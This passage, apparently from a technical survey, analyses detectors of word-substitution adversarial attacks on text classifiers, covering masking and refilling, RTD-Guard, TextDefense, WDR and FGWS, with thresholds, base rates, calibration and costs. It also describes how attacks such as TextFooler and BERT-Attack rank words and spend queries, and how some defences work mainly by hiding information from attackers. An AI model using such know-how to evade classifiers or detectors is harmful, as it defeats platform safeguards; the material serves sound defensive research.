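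3. Repeat this for every word.
4. Compute the share of refilled texts that keep the original label, and flag the text as adversarial if the share is below a threshold.

A 40-word news item produces 120 refilled texts. If 114 of them keep the label, its score is 0.95.

Zhang and colleagues reason that adversarial texts lie outside the region that normal texts occupy, and that a language model trained on normal text moves them back into it. A simpler account also fits. In a clean text, the model often restores the original word or a near equivalent, so the label stays the same. In an attacked text, it tends to replace the odd word with an ordinary one, which may change the wrong label. If so, the same predictability that makes input marginalization a poor way to explain predictions would protect clean texts from false alarms.

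To test the refilling step, Zhang and colleagues ran MLMD without it on AG News, using only the masked texts. These are its accuracies in telling attacked from clean items, averaged over four attacks (PWWS, TextFooler, TextBugger and DeepWordBug):

| Victim classifier | Masked only | Masked and refilled |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.8% | 95.8% |
| ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT | 94.2% | 96.1% |
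| Convolutional network | 93.0% | 96.2% |
| Recurrent network | 91.7% | 95.4% |

Refilling helped in all 16 combinations of classifier and attack, but only by one to five points, so much of the signal is evidently present without it.

*Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* applies the same procedure only to the 30% of words with the largest gradients. This version, GradMLMD, scores a text by how many of its refilled versions change the label, so a high score suggests an attack. Leaving out the refilling step lowered its accuracy by about four points on average. Using one filler per word instead of three made little difference, so the benefit of refilling probably doesn't come just from running the classifier more often.

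The same experiments also tested refilling with GradMask, which hides several words together. Refilling raised its accuracy, averaged over AG News and IMDB, by about two points when the victim was BERT and by about six when it was a convolutional network. If the out-of-distribution objection is right, we would expect this difference, because a convolutional network has never been trained on the mask token. But GradMask without refilling was also much less accurate on the convolutional network, so it had more room to improve.

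Checking which positions change the label when MLMD refills them would be a poor way to find the changed words. In an analysis of AG News items attacked with TextFooler, at least one of the three fillers changed the label at about 54% of positions, and all three did at about 15%. (The analysis reports the lower of two averages, one for clean items and one for attacked items. These figures almost certainly describe the attacked items, because refilling seldom changes a clean item's label.) In Li and colleagues' tests, TextFooler changed about 22% of the words in such items, so many of the positions that changed the label must have held untouched words. Refilling those positions helps to detect the attack, but if a defender flagged every position that changed the label, most of the flagged words would be false alarms.

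### Replacing words that another method has chosen

RTD-Guard, which picks out five suspicious tokens before it runs the victim classifier, allows a more direct comparison of the four choices. Zhu and colleagues kept the selected tokens the same and changed only what took their place. The AUCs on AG News were:

| Replacement | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 97.5% |
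| Predicted words | 98.0% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 97.2% |
| Unknown-word token | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| Deletion | 97.6% | 97.4% | 96.5% | 96.5% |

The mask token did best against every attack, but the largest difference in any column is 1.3 points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that finding the right tokens matters much more than how one neutralises them.

That conclusion does not carry over to a leave-one-out ranking. RTD-Guard uses a separate model to choose the tokens, so an unusual response to the replacement can affect only the size of one final change in confidence. In a leave-one-out ranking, the replacement also affects which words rank highest, because every word's score includes the classifier's response to the gap. Two replacements could therefore give the same AUC in this test and still rank the words of a text differently. Finding out which replacement ranks best would require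 computing all four rankings for the same attacked texts and checking where the changed words fall in each.

### Random masking and voting

A defender can also use masking to label a text without scoring any words. *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) makes 11 copies of a text, masks a random 30% of the words in each, and has BERT fill the gaps. BERT is first trained further on texts from the same collection so that its replacements suit the subject. The classifier then labels all 11 copies, and a vote decides the final label.

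They compared three ways of voting. Suppose the classifier's confidence in the first of two classes is 0.90, 0.76, 1.00, 0.81 and 0.16 on five copies. Averaging gives that class 0.726. Counting votes gives it 0.8, because four of the five copies favour it. Winner-takes-all gives it 1 and the other class 0. All three methods produce the same label, but someone querying the system sees different numbers.

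The voting method had a large effect on BERT's accuracy under attack on AG News:

| Defence | DeepWordBug | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 16.5% |
| Averaging | 68.9% | 53.5% |
| Counting votes | 79.2% | 69.3% |
| Winner-takes-all | 87.8% | 84.0% |

Accuracy on unaltered items stayed at about 96%. On IMDB, winner-takes-all raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 0.9% to 64%, though Gietz and Kalita tested only 100 reviews.

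All three versions mask and refill in the same way, so those steps cannot explain the 30-point difference between averaging and winner-takes-all under TextFooler. The difference probably comes from how the attack works. Gietz and Kalita ran a new attack against each version, and TextFooler relies on small falls in confidence to guide its changes. With winner-takes-all, the output stays the same until the vote flips. Much of MaskPure's success may therefore come from hiding information from the attacker. The results do not show how well it corrects text that someone has already attacked, which is the problem a defender usually has.

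Random masking also misses most of the changes in any one copy. If the attacker changed nine words, a copy hides about three on average. A given changed word has only about an 8% chance of being hidden in a majority of the 11 copies. Gietz and Kalita also estimate that, for more than half of AG News items, the method can be guaranteed to withstand one changed word with 30% masking and two with 60%.

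### Classifiers without a mask token

Many newer classifiers are built on generative models such as GPT and Llama. These models are trained to predict the next word from the words before it, so they usually have no mask token. If a defender types "[MASK]" into the text, the tokenizer treats it as ordinary text and may split it into several tokens. The defender can instead delete the word, replace it with a neutral word, or have a separate masked language model fill the gap.

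Filler phrases such as "um" and "you know" may be close to neutral for language models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different team from RTD-Guard's) added such phrases to prompts for four generative models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and accuracy hardly changed. Swapping two letters in 10% of the words lowered accuracy far more. On school mathematics problems, for example, Google's Gemma 2 model scored 80.4% on the original prompts, 80.2% with the added phrases and 58.6% with the swapped letters.

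They attribute the damage to misspellings, which break up into rare sub-word pieces. A placeholder made of familiar whole words may therefore disturb a generative classifier less than an unusual string would. The evidence is indirect because they added words to intact sentences and did not remove any.

Filling the gap with a separate model avoids the problem, since the classifier then receives only ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues showed that refilling works with convolutional and recurrent networks that were never trained on a mask token, but they did not test a generative classifier.

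### Repairing the located words

After locating the suspicious words, a defender can permanently replace each one with a language model's best filler. How good the repair must be depends on the task. A topic classifier can still give the right label after a very incomplete repair, as in RTD-Guard's cycling example, but other tasks need a much better one.

The typo study by Zhu and colleagues tested repair on such tasks. They swapped letters in 10% of the words in mathematics problems (GSM8K) and in yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). They then tried to correct the prompts without access to the originals, in two steps:

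1. Flag a word by combining three signals: how rare it is, how unexpected a small language model finds it, and how many sub-word pieces it breaks into for its length.
2. Replace each flagged word with the most common known word that is at most two letter edits away.

None of the three signals requires removing a word and running the model again, so this was not a test of leave-one-out scores. Flagging worked fairly well, with an F1 between 0.77 and 0.81. The second step restored the original word in 67% of cases, or 70% in a more cautious version that allowed only one edit.

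Yet repair did not recover a statistically significant amount of the lost accuracy in any of the eight combinations of four models and two tasks. In one combination, it made accuracy significantly worse.

Zhu and colleagues give two reasons. First, a wrong correction can do more harm than the typo, because a misspelling is at least visibly wrong, whereas a fluent wrong word changes the meaning without any sign of an error. Second, a mistyped number can't be corrected, because it is still a valid number and nothing marks it as an error or points to the original. When a typo changed a number in a problem that the model had previously solved, the model got the problem wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% when typos changed only other words.

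The study used 100 examples for each combination, so it could have missed small improvements. This matters most for the yes-or-no questions, where typos in a related experiment lowered accuracy by only 4 to 10 points, leaving little to recover.

These were random typos, and synonym attacks need a different repair. "Tough" is spelled correctly, and no small edit turns it into "worst", so the defender needs a model that predicts words from context. That context may contain other changed words, such as "silly" in the film review.

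Letting a generative model rewrite the whole prompt is even riskier. When Zhu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 correct its prompts before answering, its accuracy on the yes-or-no questions with mistyped letters fell from 73% to 13%, because it had rewritten parts of the passage that the questions were about.

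## From word scores to a decision: choosing a threshold

A defender who has scored every word still has to decide which words to flag as changed and whether to treat the whole text as an attack. Each decision has its own threshold, so the results can conflict. A detector can flag a text without flagging any word in it, and a word threshold can flag words in a text that nobody has altered.

### Which words to flag

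A defender can flag every word whose score exceeds a fixed drop, or flag a fixed number of top-ranked words (the top k). It is also possible to sort the scores and cut the list at its widest gap, or to flag a word only if masking it changes the predicted class. The film review shows how these rules differ, using the four words with known logits in each version:

| Rule | Flagged in the attacked review | Flagged in the clean review |
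|---|---|---|
| Drop above 0.3 | tough, silly | none |
| Drop above 0.2 | tough, silly, absolutely | none |
| Top two words | tough, silly | worst, sick |
| Words above the widest gap | tough, silly | worst |
| Masking changes the class | tough, silly | none |

Sabir and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.3, which gives the right answer here only narrowly, because "absolutely" scores 0.295. A fixed threshold also does not account for the text's starting confidence. If masking a word lowers the confidence from 0.55 to 0.35, the label changes, but the word scores only 0.20 and is not flagged.

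The top-k rule always returns k words, even from a clean text, so it is useful only when there is other evidence of an attack. It also requires a guess at how many words the attacker changed. With k = 1 it misses "silly", and with k = 3 it wrongly includes "absolutely". Tuck and Verma use a top-k rule only to choose 20 words to examine further, and Zhu and colleagues use one only to choose 5. Both leave the decision to a later step.

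The gap rule adapts to each text, but it depends heavily on whether drops are measured in probability or in margin. The widest gap between neighbouring probability drops is 0.63 in the attacked review and 0.03 in the clean one, so a minimum gap of 0.1 would stop the rule from flagging "worst" in the clean review. For drops in margin, the widest gaps are 3.54 and 3.33, and no sensible minimum separates them. Saturation of the probability helps here because it hides the natural importance of "worst".

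Flagging a word when masking it changes the class is the same as flagging every word with a negative WDR. This rule needs no tuning and works even if the classifier returns only a label. With two classes, its threshold varies by text, because the drop in confidence has to exceed the starting confidence minus 0.5. That is 0.48 for the attacked review but only 0.05 for a text that starts at 0.55. Low starting confidence is common in attacked texts. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a different team from TextShield's, point out in *TextDefense* that standard attacks stop as soon as the classifier picks the wrong class, which leaves most of their texts close to the decision boundary. Masking an ordinary word in such a text may well change the label too.

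### From flagged words to a flagged text

The simplest text rule is to flag a text if any of its words is flagged, but longer texts then have more chances to produce a false alarm. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) gives median lengths of 16 words for SST-2 film-review sentences, 44 for AG News items and 161 for IMDB reviews. Suppose each word of a clean text has a 0.1% chance of crossing the word threshold, independently of the others. A clean text of n words then has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of being flagged, which at the median lengths is 1.6% for SST-2, 4.3% for AG News and 15% for IMDB.

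Real words are not independent or equally likely to cross the threshold, but the calculation shows why a word threshold that looks strict can still flag many texts. Most detectors therefore compute one score for the whole text and compare it with a threshold.

### Training a detector on sorted scores

Mosca and colleagues leave the combining of the word scores to a trained classifier:

1. Attack a collection of texts, so that each original has an adversarial counterpart.
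2. Compute the WDR of every word in both versions.
3. Sort each text's values and add zeros to the shorter lists until all lists have the same length.
4. Train a classifier on these lists to tell originals from attacks.
5. For a new text, repeat steps 2 and 3 and give the list to the classifier, which returns a probability that the text is adversarial. Flag the text if the probability exceeds a cut-off, normally 0.5.

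For step 4 they chose XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Their model has 29 trees, each at most three questions deep. The choice of classifier made little difference, because six kinds reached F1 scores between 90.4% and 92.4% on the same data.

The WDR detector was trained on 3,000 texts, half of them PWWS attacks on IMDB reviews. On new reviews attacked in the same way, it had an F1 of 92.1% and caught 94.2% of the attacks. FGWS, a detector based on word frequency, had an F1 of 89.5% and caught 82.7%. Without retraining, the WDR detector had an F1 of 94.2% on TextFooler's attacks, 88.0% on BAE's, and 93.1% on PWWS attacks on AG News. The AG News result is notable because that dataset has four classes, while the training texts had two.

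Mosca and colleagues then varied the cut-off. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, as in their tests:

| Cut-off | Attacks caught | Clean texts passed | Clean texts wrongly flagged | Share of flagged texts that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.2% | 89.5% | 10.5% | 90.1% |
| 0.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 88.5% |
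| 0.3 | 97.6% | 85.9% | 14.1% | 87.4% |
| 0.15 | 98.4% | 82.3% | 17.7% | 84.8% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.15 reduces missed attacks from 4.8% to 1.6% but raises false alarms from 10.5% to 17.7%. Mosca and colleagues describe this drawback as small because their precision falls only from 92.5% to 91.5%. Those figures match the average of two precisions, one for flagged texts and one for passed texts. Precision for passed texts rises because the detector misses fewer attacks, and in the average this offsets most of the fall in precision for flagged texts. Someone who has to read the flagged texts would care about the precision for those texts, which falls by more than five points.

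### TextDefense: adding up moderate drops

TextDefense has no trained detector. It deletes each word in turn, records the fall in confidence s, and computes

H = −Σ |sᵢ| log |sᵢ|

over all the words. If H exceeds a cut-off, it flags the text. The absolute value is there because some scores are negative.

The formula is that of entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over a set of outcomes. Entropy normally applies to numbers that add up to 1, which word scores do not, so H behaves in an unusual way. A word's contribution is zero at a score of 0, rises to a maximum of 0.37 at a score of 0.37, and falls back to zero at a score of 1. The film review gives these contributions, using natural logarithms:

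| Version and word | Score | Contribution to H |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked: tough | 0.957 | 0.04 |
| Attacked: silly | 0.922 | 0.07 |
| Attacked: absolutely | 0.295 | 0.36 |
| Attacked: realized | 0.063 | 0.17 |
| Clean: worst | 0.030 | 0.11 |
| Clean: sick, absolutely, realized | below 0.001 | below 0.01 in total |

The words that most clearly reveal the attack contribute almost nothing to H. "Realized", which the attacker didn't change, adds more than "tough" and "silly" together, and "worst" in the clean review adds more than "tough" in the attacked one. H is therefore unsuitable for locating changed words, but it can still detect attacks because many unchanged words in an attacked text have moderate scores.

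The method is based on a pattern that Shen and colleagues observed. In some clean texts, no single deletion mattered, while in others a few task-relevant words had high scores and the rest scored near zero. In attacked texts, many words had high scores, including irrelevant ones.

Their comparison of other ways to summarise the scores supports this account. The range (highest score minus lowest) had an AUC between 0.889 and 0.929 across three attacks. The interquartile range, which they call the quartile deviation, ignores the top and bottom quarters of the list, yet it did much better than the range. Its average AUC was 0.972, close to the 0.975 for H. In one of their experiments, TextFooler changed about 10% of the words and PWWS about 8%, so even if all the changed words were at the top of the list, the quartiles would usually fall on unchanged words. The most extreme score in a text is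 evidently a weaker sign of attack than a general rise in the others.

The printed formula is a sum, but the published values fit an average per word better. A single word with a score of 0.03 adds 0.11 to the sum, which is already above every cut-off Shen and colleagues recommend. Their plotted values of H range only from 0 to 0.25, although their texts average up to 228 words. They also find that scoring a few randomly chosen words gives nearly the same H as scoring all of them, which would be true of an average but not of a sum. Using the printed formula with the published cut-offs would therefore flag almost every text. Averaged over the four words, the attacked review scores 0.16 and the clean one 0.03, so every recommended cut-off classifies both correctly.

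To choose a cut-off, the defender attacks some texts of their own and takes the value with the highest F1. With 1,000 adversarial texts made by TextBugger and TextFooler, Shen and colleagues obtained:

| Cut-off | Attacks caught | Clean texts wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 100% | 17% | 0.920 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 14% | 0.927 |
| 0.06 | 97% | 11% | 0.932 |
| 0.07 | 95% | 9% | 0.932 |

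The suggested thresholds are 0.04 for stronger protection and 0.07 for fewer false alarms. F1 is a poor guide for choosing between them because it changes by about one point while false alarms nearly double.

The best cut-off stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 for all seven attacks tested and for samples of 50 to 500 texts. A defender can therefore find a reasonable cut-off from a small sample, but cannot estimate its false positive rate precisely. In the sample of 50, a cut-off of 0.04 wrongly flagged seven clean texts, or 14%. With so few texts, the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 26%.

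### RTD-Guard: one change in confidence

RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious tokens in a text together, so it has only one change in confidence to compare with its threshold. The threshold is 0.09 on the squared change, which corresponds to a change of 0.3 in confidence. A drop from 0.98 to 0.65 exceeds the threshold even though the label stays the same. With two classes, a drop from 0.60 to 0.40 changes the label but is too small to exceed the threshold.

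Each text is tested only once, so a long text has no extra chances to cross the threshold. Length still matters, because five tokens make up roughly 11% of a typical news item but only about 3% of a typical IMDB review.

Zhu and colleagues also report that RTD-Guard catches between 96.3% and 100% of attacks, across 12 combinations of collection and attack, when 10% of clean texts are wrongly flagged. These figures allow a fair comparison between detectors, but the cut-off is set separately in each test to produce that false-alarm rate, and it need not be 0.09.

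### When attacks are rare

All these results come from tests in which attacks make up a large part of the texts, often half. On a real platform they may be far rarer. Let π be the share of incoming texts that are attacks, T the share of attacks that the detector catches, and F the share of clean texts that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged texts that are real attacks is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

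Take TextDefense at its cut-off of 0.07, with T = 95% and F = 9%, and suppose that one text in 1,000 is adversarial. Out of 100,000 texts, 100 are attacks and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9% of the 99,900 clean texts, which is 8,991. Only 95 of the 9,086 flagged texts, or about 1%, are attacks. The proportion depends on how common attacks are:

| Share of texts that are attacks | Real attacks among flagged texts, cut-off 0.07 | Real attacks among flagged texts, cut-off 0.04 |
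|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 85% |
| 10% | 54% | 40% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 5.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% |

The first row shows a balanced test. The detector is equally good in every row, with the same T and F. The rows differ in the number of clean texts that can produce false alarms, which a balanced test keeps artificially low. Precision and F1 depend on the mix of texts, so their values from a balanced test don't apply to a platform where attacks are rare.

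If one text in 1,000 is an attack, a moderator would read about 96 flagged texts for each attack found. That may be worthwhile if a missed attack does serious harm, but a system that automatically blocked flagged texts would mostly block honest users. For half of the flagged texts to be real attacks, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, roughly a hundredth of the rates in these studies.

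The same arithmetic applies to lowering a cut-off. Mosca and colleagues suggest a lower cut-off where a missed attack would be disastrous, particularly if attacks are infrequent and extra false alarms do little harm. But at one attack in 1,000, going from 0.5 to 0.15 flags about 2,250 more clean texts for each additional attack it catches. That number rises as attacks become rarer, which makes the false alarms harder to tolerate.

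The detector's probability also needs correcting for how rare attacks are. A detector trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked texts gives probabilities that apply only when half of all texts are attacks. If only one text in 1,000 is an attack, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of 0.1%, and the output would have to reach 0.999 before an attack was as likely as not.

The base rate matters for words too. BERT-Attack changes about 6 of the 157 words in an average Yelp review. A rule that caught 95% of the changed words and wrongly flagged 9% of the others would flag about 6 changed words and 14 unchanged ones. This assumes the review is a real attack. If the review was flagged by mistake, every word flagged in it is a false alarm.

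### Which texts are in the test

The composition of a test affects the false positive rate as well as precision. At a cut-off of 0.05, TextDefense wrongly flagged between 9% and 19% of clean texts, depending on the attack, even though an attack cannot change the score of a text it has not altered.

This is probably because Shen and colleagues tested each attack's successful texts together with their originals, so the clean texts were the ones that the attack had managed to break. The 19% belongs to BAE, which succeeded on only 41% of texts, and the 9% to an attack that succeeded on 97%. Texts that a weak attack can break are presumably fragile to begin with, and so have high scores even before the attack. WDR's F1 and recall on IMDB imply a similar difference, with about 10% of clean reviews wrongly flagged in the PWWS test and about 20% in the BAE test.

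Ordinary traffic also contains texts that resist attack, which should lower the false positive rate. But it contains texts that the classifier gets wrong without any attacker, and these should raise the rate, because an ordinary error can produce the same scores as an attack, as "revelatory" did. A set made up of the originals from successful attacks leaves these texts out, because an attack starts from a text that the classifier gets right. Yoo and colleagues describe two ways of building a test, with the clean and attacked texts taken either from separate samples or from the same one. Both can include clean texts that the classifier gets wrong.

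They also suggest adding attacks that failed to change the label, to bring the test closer to real conditions. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023) did this in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*. Their detector shifts a text's word vectors by a fixed amount and flags the text if the label changes. On AG News items attacked with TextFooler, its accuracy was 95.8% with successful attacks only and 88.6% with failed ones included. Missing a failed attack does no immediate harm, because the text still gets the right label, but an operator who wants to know who is probing the system would want to find it.

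### Calibration and text length

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right about 80% of the texts it labels with a confidence of 0.80. A threshold on a drop in confidence depends on calibration because an overconfident classifier's confidence is so close to 1 that masking even an important word lowers it only slightly.

A common way to correct overconfidence is to divide all the logits by a constant, which changes the confidence but never the predicted class. If the constant is 2, the scores in the film review change as follows:

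| Version and word | Original score | Score with halved logits |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked: tough | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Attacked: silly | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Attacked: absolutely | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Attacked: realized | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Clean: worst | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The score of "worst" quadruples, but the score of "absolutely" barely changes. The average contribution to H over the clean review's four words rises from 0.03 to 0.07, so a TextDefense cut-off of 0.06 would now flag the clean review. The labels, the ranking of the words, and the set of words whose removal changes the class all stay the same. An operator who recalibrates or retrains the classifier therefore has to set any threshold on confidence again, as does a customer whose provider updates a rented model.

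The suitable threshold also depends on text length. Under the per-word average, a word with a score of 0.3 adds 0.36 divided by the length of the text. Two such words put a 16-word tweet past the cut-off of 0.04, whereas a 228-word review would need 26. Clean tweets can therefore exceed the cut-off because of a couple of words that rightly matter. Shen and colleagues recommend 0.06 for Amazon and IMDb reviews but 0.07 for tweets, where TextDefense still wrongly flags 14% to 20% of clean texts.

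WDR's results suggest that a cut-off that works well on one kind of text can work badly on another. Mosca and colleagues trained their detector on long IMDB reviews and applied it unchanged to a collection of short ones. It still caught 85.1% of the attacks on the short reviews, but its F1 fell to 74.1%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 36% of the clean short reviews, compared with about 10% of the long ones.

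### Setting a threshold from clean texts alone

A defender who has no examples of attacks can still control the false positive rate, because that rate depends only on clean texts. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, set the final threshold of FGWS in this way. FGWS replaces rare words with more common synonyms and flags the text if the confidence in the predicted class falls by more than a threshold γ. They chose γ so that it flagged at most 10% of the unaltered texts in a validation set. On new texts, it flagged 9.3% of IMDb reviews and 11.4% of SST-2 sentences, so the limit held approximately. (They did use attacks to tune another setting, which determines how rare a word must be before FGWS replaces it.)

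The same procedure works for any score:

1. Collect clean texts from the source that the classifier will serve, leaving out those it was trained on, since it may be unusually confident about them.
2. Compute the text score for each one. This could be the largest drop, H, or the output of a trained detector.
3. Decide what share of clean texts it is acceptable to flag, and set the threshold at the score that only this share exceeds.
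4. Check the false positive rate on a second set of clean texts, separately for short and long ones. If the rates differ, give each group its own threshold.
5. Repeat the procedure whenever the classifier changes.

A strict limit on the false-positive rate requires many clean texts. Even if a threshold flags none of 3,000 clean texts, the defender can be only about 95% sure that the true false-positive rate is below 0.1%. The texts must also actually be clean. If they come from live traffic, undetected attacks among them will tend to have high scores and push the threshold up.

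Clean texts cannot show how many attacks a threshold will catch. Mozes and colleagues needed actual attacks to find that, at 10% false alarms, FGWS caught 76.4% of PWWS attacks on IMDb reviews and 65.6% of those on SST-2 sentences. AUC does not give the catch rate at a particular threshold either, because it averages over all thresholds. Suppose that 1% of clean texts score higher than every attack, and that every attack scores higher than the remaining 99%. The AUC is then 0.99, but a threshold strict enough to flag only 0.1% of clean texts would catch no attacks.

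## The cost in model calls and ways to reduce it

Computing the scores takes much longer than applying a threshold, which takes almost no time. The classifier runs n + 1 times for a text of n words, which is 45 runs for a 44-word news item and 216 for an IMDB review of average length (215 words).

Each run also takes more computation on a longer text. Most of BERT's arithmetic repeats the same multiplications for every piece of the text, so it grows in proportion to length. Attention compares every piece with every other, so it grows with the square of the length. In the usual size of BERT, attention on a text of n pieces takes about n/4,600 as much computation as the rest of the model, or 11% at BERT's limit of 512 pieces. Scoring every word takes one run per word, so the total computation grows roughly with n². On much longer inputs, attention takes most of the computation, and the growth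 approaches n³.

Waiting time can be much shorter than these totals suggest. No masked copy depends on the result of another, so a defender can send them all to the classifier in a single call, as OpenAttack's version of BERT-Attack does. A graphics processor with spare capacity can handle many short texts in little more time than one. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, though, and a processor already busy with other messages has no spare capacity.

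Feng and colleagues removed one word permanently, then scored the remaining words again. The rounds of this procedure can't be batched together because each depends on the result of the one before. Removing every word from an n-word item this way takes up to n(n + 1)/2 masked runs, or 990 for a 44-word item.

Someone who rents a classifier may also face a limit on calls. *LimeAttack* (2024), by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (not the RTD-Guard team), gives 200 calls per minute as a typical limit for Hugging Face's free service. If every masked copy counts as a call, checking an IMDB review of average length takes more than a minute.

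### Measured times

Zhu and colleagues timed RTD-Guard and other detectors on 2,444 AG News texts with a BERT classifier:

| Method | Total time | Multiple of the classifier's own time |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 8.9 s | 1 |
| RTD-Guard | 35.3 s | 4.0 |
| GradMask | 168.3 s | 18.9 |
| WDR | 384.1 s | 43.2 |

WDR masks every word, and the median AG News text has 44 words, so the formula predicts a multiple of about 45. The measured multiple was 43, which suggests that each masked copy took about as long as an ordinary text and that batching gave WDR no extra speedup.

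The number of runs explains the other two times less well. GradMask needs two runs of the classifier and one backward pass to compute the gradients. A backward pass usually takes about as long as two runs, so GradMask should take about four times as long as the classifier alone, but the reported figure is nineteen. Zhu and colleagues attribute its slowness to the gradients, but much of it may come from the implementation.

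Of RTD-Guard's 35.3 seconds, two runs of the classifier take 17.8 and the separate model that picks out suspicious words takes 17.5. Replacing that model with one that has 1/24 as many parameters only cuts the 17.5 seconds to 11.0. Fixed overheads evidently take up much of the time on short texts, so doing far less arithmetic can save only a little time.

### What attackers spend on ranking

An attacker also pays for trying substitutes. Li and colleagues report how many times BERT-Attack queried the classifier per text, but do not say whether this includes the ranking. OpenAttack's version adds the number of words to its query counter after the ranking step, so its count does include it. If theirs does too, the ranking used roughly these shares:

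| Collection | Average length in words | Average queries | Queries left for substitutes | Share spent on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news articles | 885 | 1,558 | 673 | 57% |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 454 | 239 | 47% |
| Yelp reviews | 157 | 273 | 116 | 58% |
| AG News items | 43 | 213 | 170 | 20% |
| MNLI hypotheses | 11 | 19 | 8 | 58% |

AG News stands out because BERT-Attack changes about seven words per news item, roughly as many as in a Yelp review, even though a news item has far fewer words to rank.

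Besides querying the model, the attacker also has to spend time generating replacement words. TextAttack's developers warn that their version of BERT-Attack is "super slow". Tuck and Verma explain that some versions are slow because they combine up to 48 suggestions for each sub-word, so a word made of four sub-words can have 48⁴, or about 5.3 million, possible replacements. They used a version that swaps whole words instead.

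An attacker ranks the words only in the texts they want to alter. A filter that scores every word has to do so for every message, even though nearly all of them are unaltered. The simplest way to reduce this work is to run a fast detector first and rank the words only in the texts it flags. If RTD-Guard flagged 10% of 2,444 clean news items, ranking the words in those would add about 38 seconds to its 35, and the total would be about a fifth of WDR's time. However, the filter would not rank the words in altered texts that the first detector misses.

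### Scoring fewer words

The other savings reduce the work on each text. For a Yelp review of 157 words, six of them changed, they compare as follows:

| Saving | Runs of the victim classifier | What remains of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 158 | Every word has a score |
| Random sample of 10 words | 11 | Each changed word has a 6% chance of a score |
| Top 5 words by gradient | 6, and a backward pass | At most five changed words have a score |
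| Top 30% of words by gradient | 49, and a backward pass | Changed words with small gradients have no score |
| Scores reused from other texts | 1, and 1 for each new word | A word has the same score in every text |
| Small surrogate model | 1 | The scores describe the surrogate |
| Groups of five words first | About 63 | Complete only if every group with a changed word stands out |

Random sampling works well for detection. Shen and colleagues tested it with TextDefense on Amazon reviews averaging 88 words:

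| Words scored | Runs | Time per text | Time per run | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7.4 ms | 2.5 ms | 0.944 |
| 10 | 11 | 27.2 ms | 2.5 ms | 0.965 |
| All | 89 | 222.7 ms | 2.5 ms | 0.975 |

Scoring ten words instead of all of them takes an eighth of the time and lowers the AUC by one point. A run took no more time on Yelp reviews than on Amazon reviews, even though the Yelp reviews were about 70% longer, probably because these texts were too short to use the processor fully. The total time therefore grew in proportion to n instead of n², and the constant time per run again confirms the formula.

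Masking only a random sample of words gives almost no information about which words were changed. In the Yelp example, about two-thirds of random ten-word samples would contain none of the six changed words. The method can still detect the attack because unchanged words also become more sensitive to masking.

### Using gradients to choose the words

A defender with white-box access can use gradients to pick the most promising words and mask only those. Tuck and Verma tested GPS with different numbers of masked words, using texts from BERT-Attack and a RoBERTa classifier. Masking 5 words gave over 98% of the F1 score that masking 50 gave. The running time grew in proportion to the number of words masked, from 28 to 249 seconds across their settings. TextShield took 111 to 233 seconds.

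That 98% refers to detection. If an attacker changed six words, a list of five must miss at least one. Tuck and Verma used lists of 20 words to get recall of more than 80% on lightly altered Yelp reviews, so a defender who wants to find the changes has reason to mask at least that many.

*Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* reports a similar saving for MLMD, which masks and refills every word. For a 40-word text, MLMD needs 40 runs of the masked language model and 120 of the classifier, plus one on the original text. GradMLMD refills only 30% of the words, which reduces these to 12 and 36. Its F1 score fell noticeably in only 5 of 48 combinations of collection, classifier and attack.

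An analysis of MLMD's results helps explain why skipping words hurts detection so little. For at least 70% of words, at most one of the three fillers changed the label, and dropping those words hardly affected detection. On average, 86% of the words that GradMLMD skips were of this kind. Refilling the other 14% often changed the label, and some of them may be words the attacker changed.

Gradients can be used to choose which words to score, but they cannot simply replace the scores. When Shen and colleagues put gradients into TextDefense's formula, the AUC fell to between 0.12 and 0.26. They conclude that a gradient does not capture a word's real importance. But an AUC that far below 0.5 means that attacked texts usually scored lower than clean ones, so the scores still contain a signal. The formula may be responsible for these lower scores. It is designed for scores between −1 and 1, but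 a gradient's size can exceed 1, and in that range the formula turns a large value into a negative contribution.

### Reusing scores and using a smaller model

*CRank* (Chen and Liu, 2021) reduces the number of model calls an attacker needs by scoring each word once and reusing the score in other texts. To score "dumb", it reverses the usual procedure by keeping that word and replacing the text around it with three mask tokens on either side. It then records the classifier's confidence in the text's correct label. The score doesn't depend on the surrounding sentence, so it applies wherever the word appears.

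They compared this with ordinary leave-one-out ranking in attacks on convolutional and recurrent classifiers:

| Collection | Success, leave-one-out | Success, CRank | Queries, leave-one-out | Queries, CRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 75.9% | 75.6% | 23 | 12 |
| AG News | 51.5% | 59.4% | 50 | 21 |
| IMDB | 73.2% | 62.8% | 233 | 43 |
| Average | 66.9% | 65.9% | 102 | 25 |

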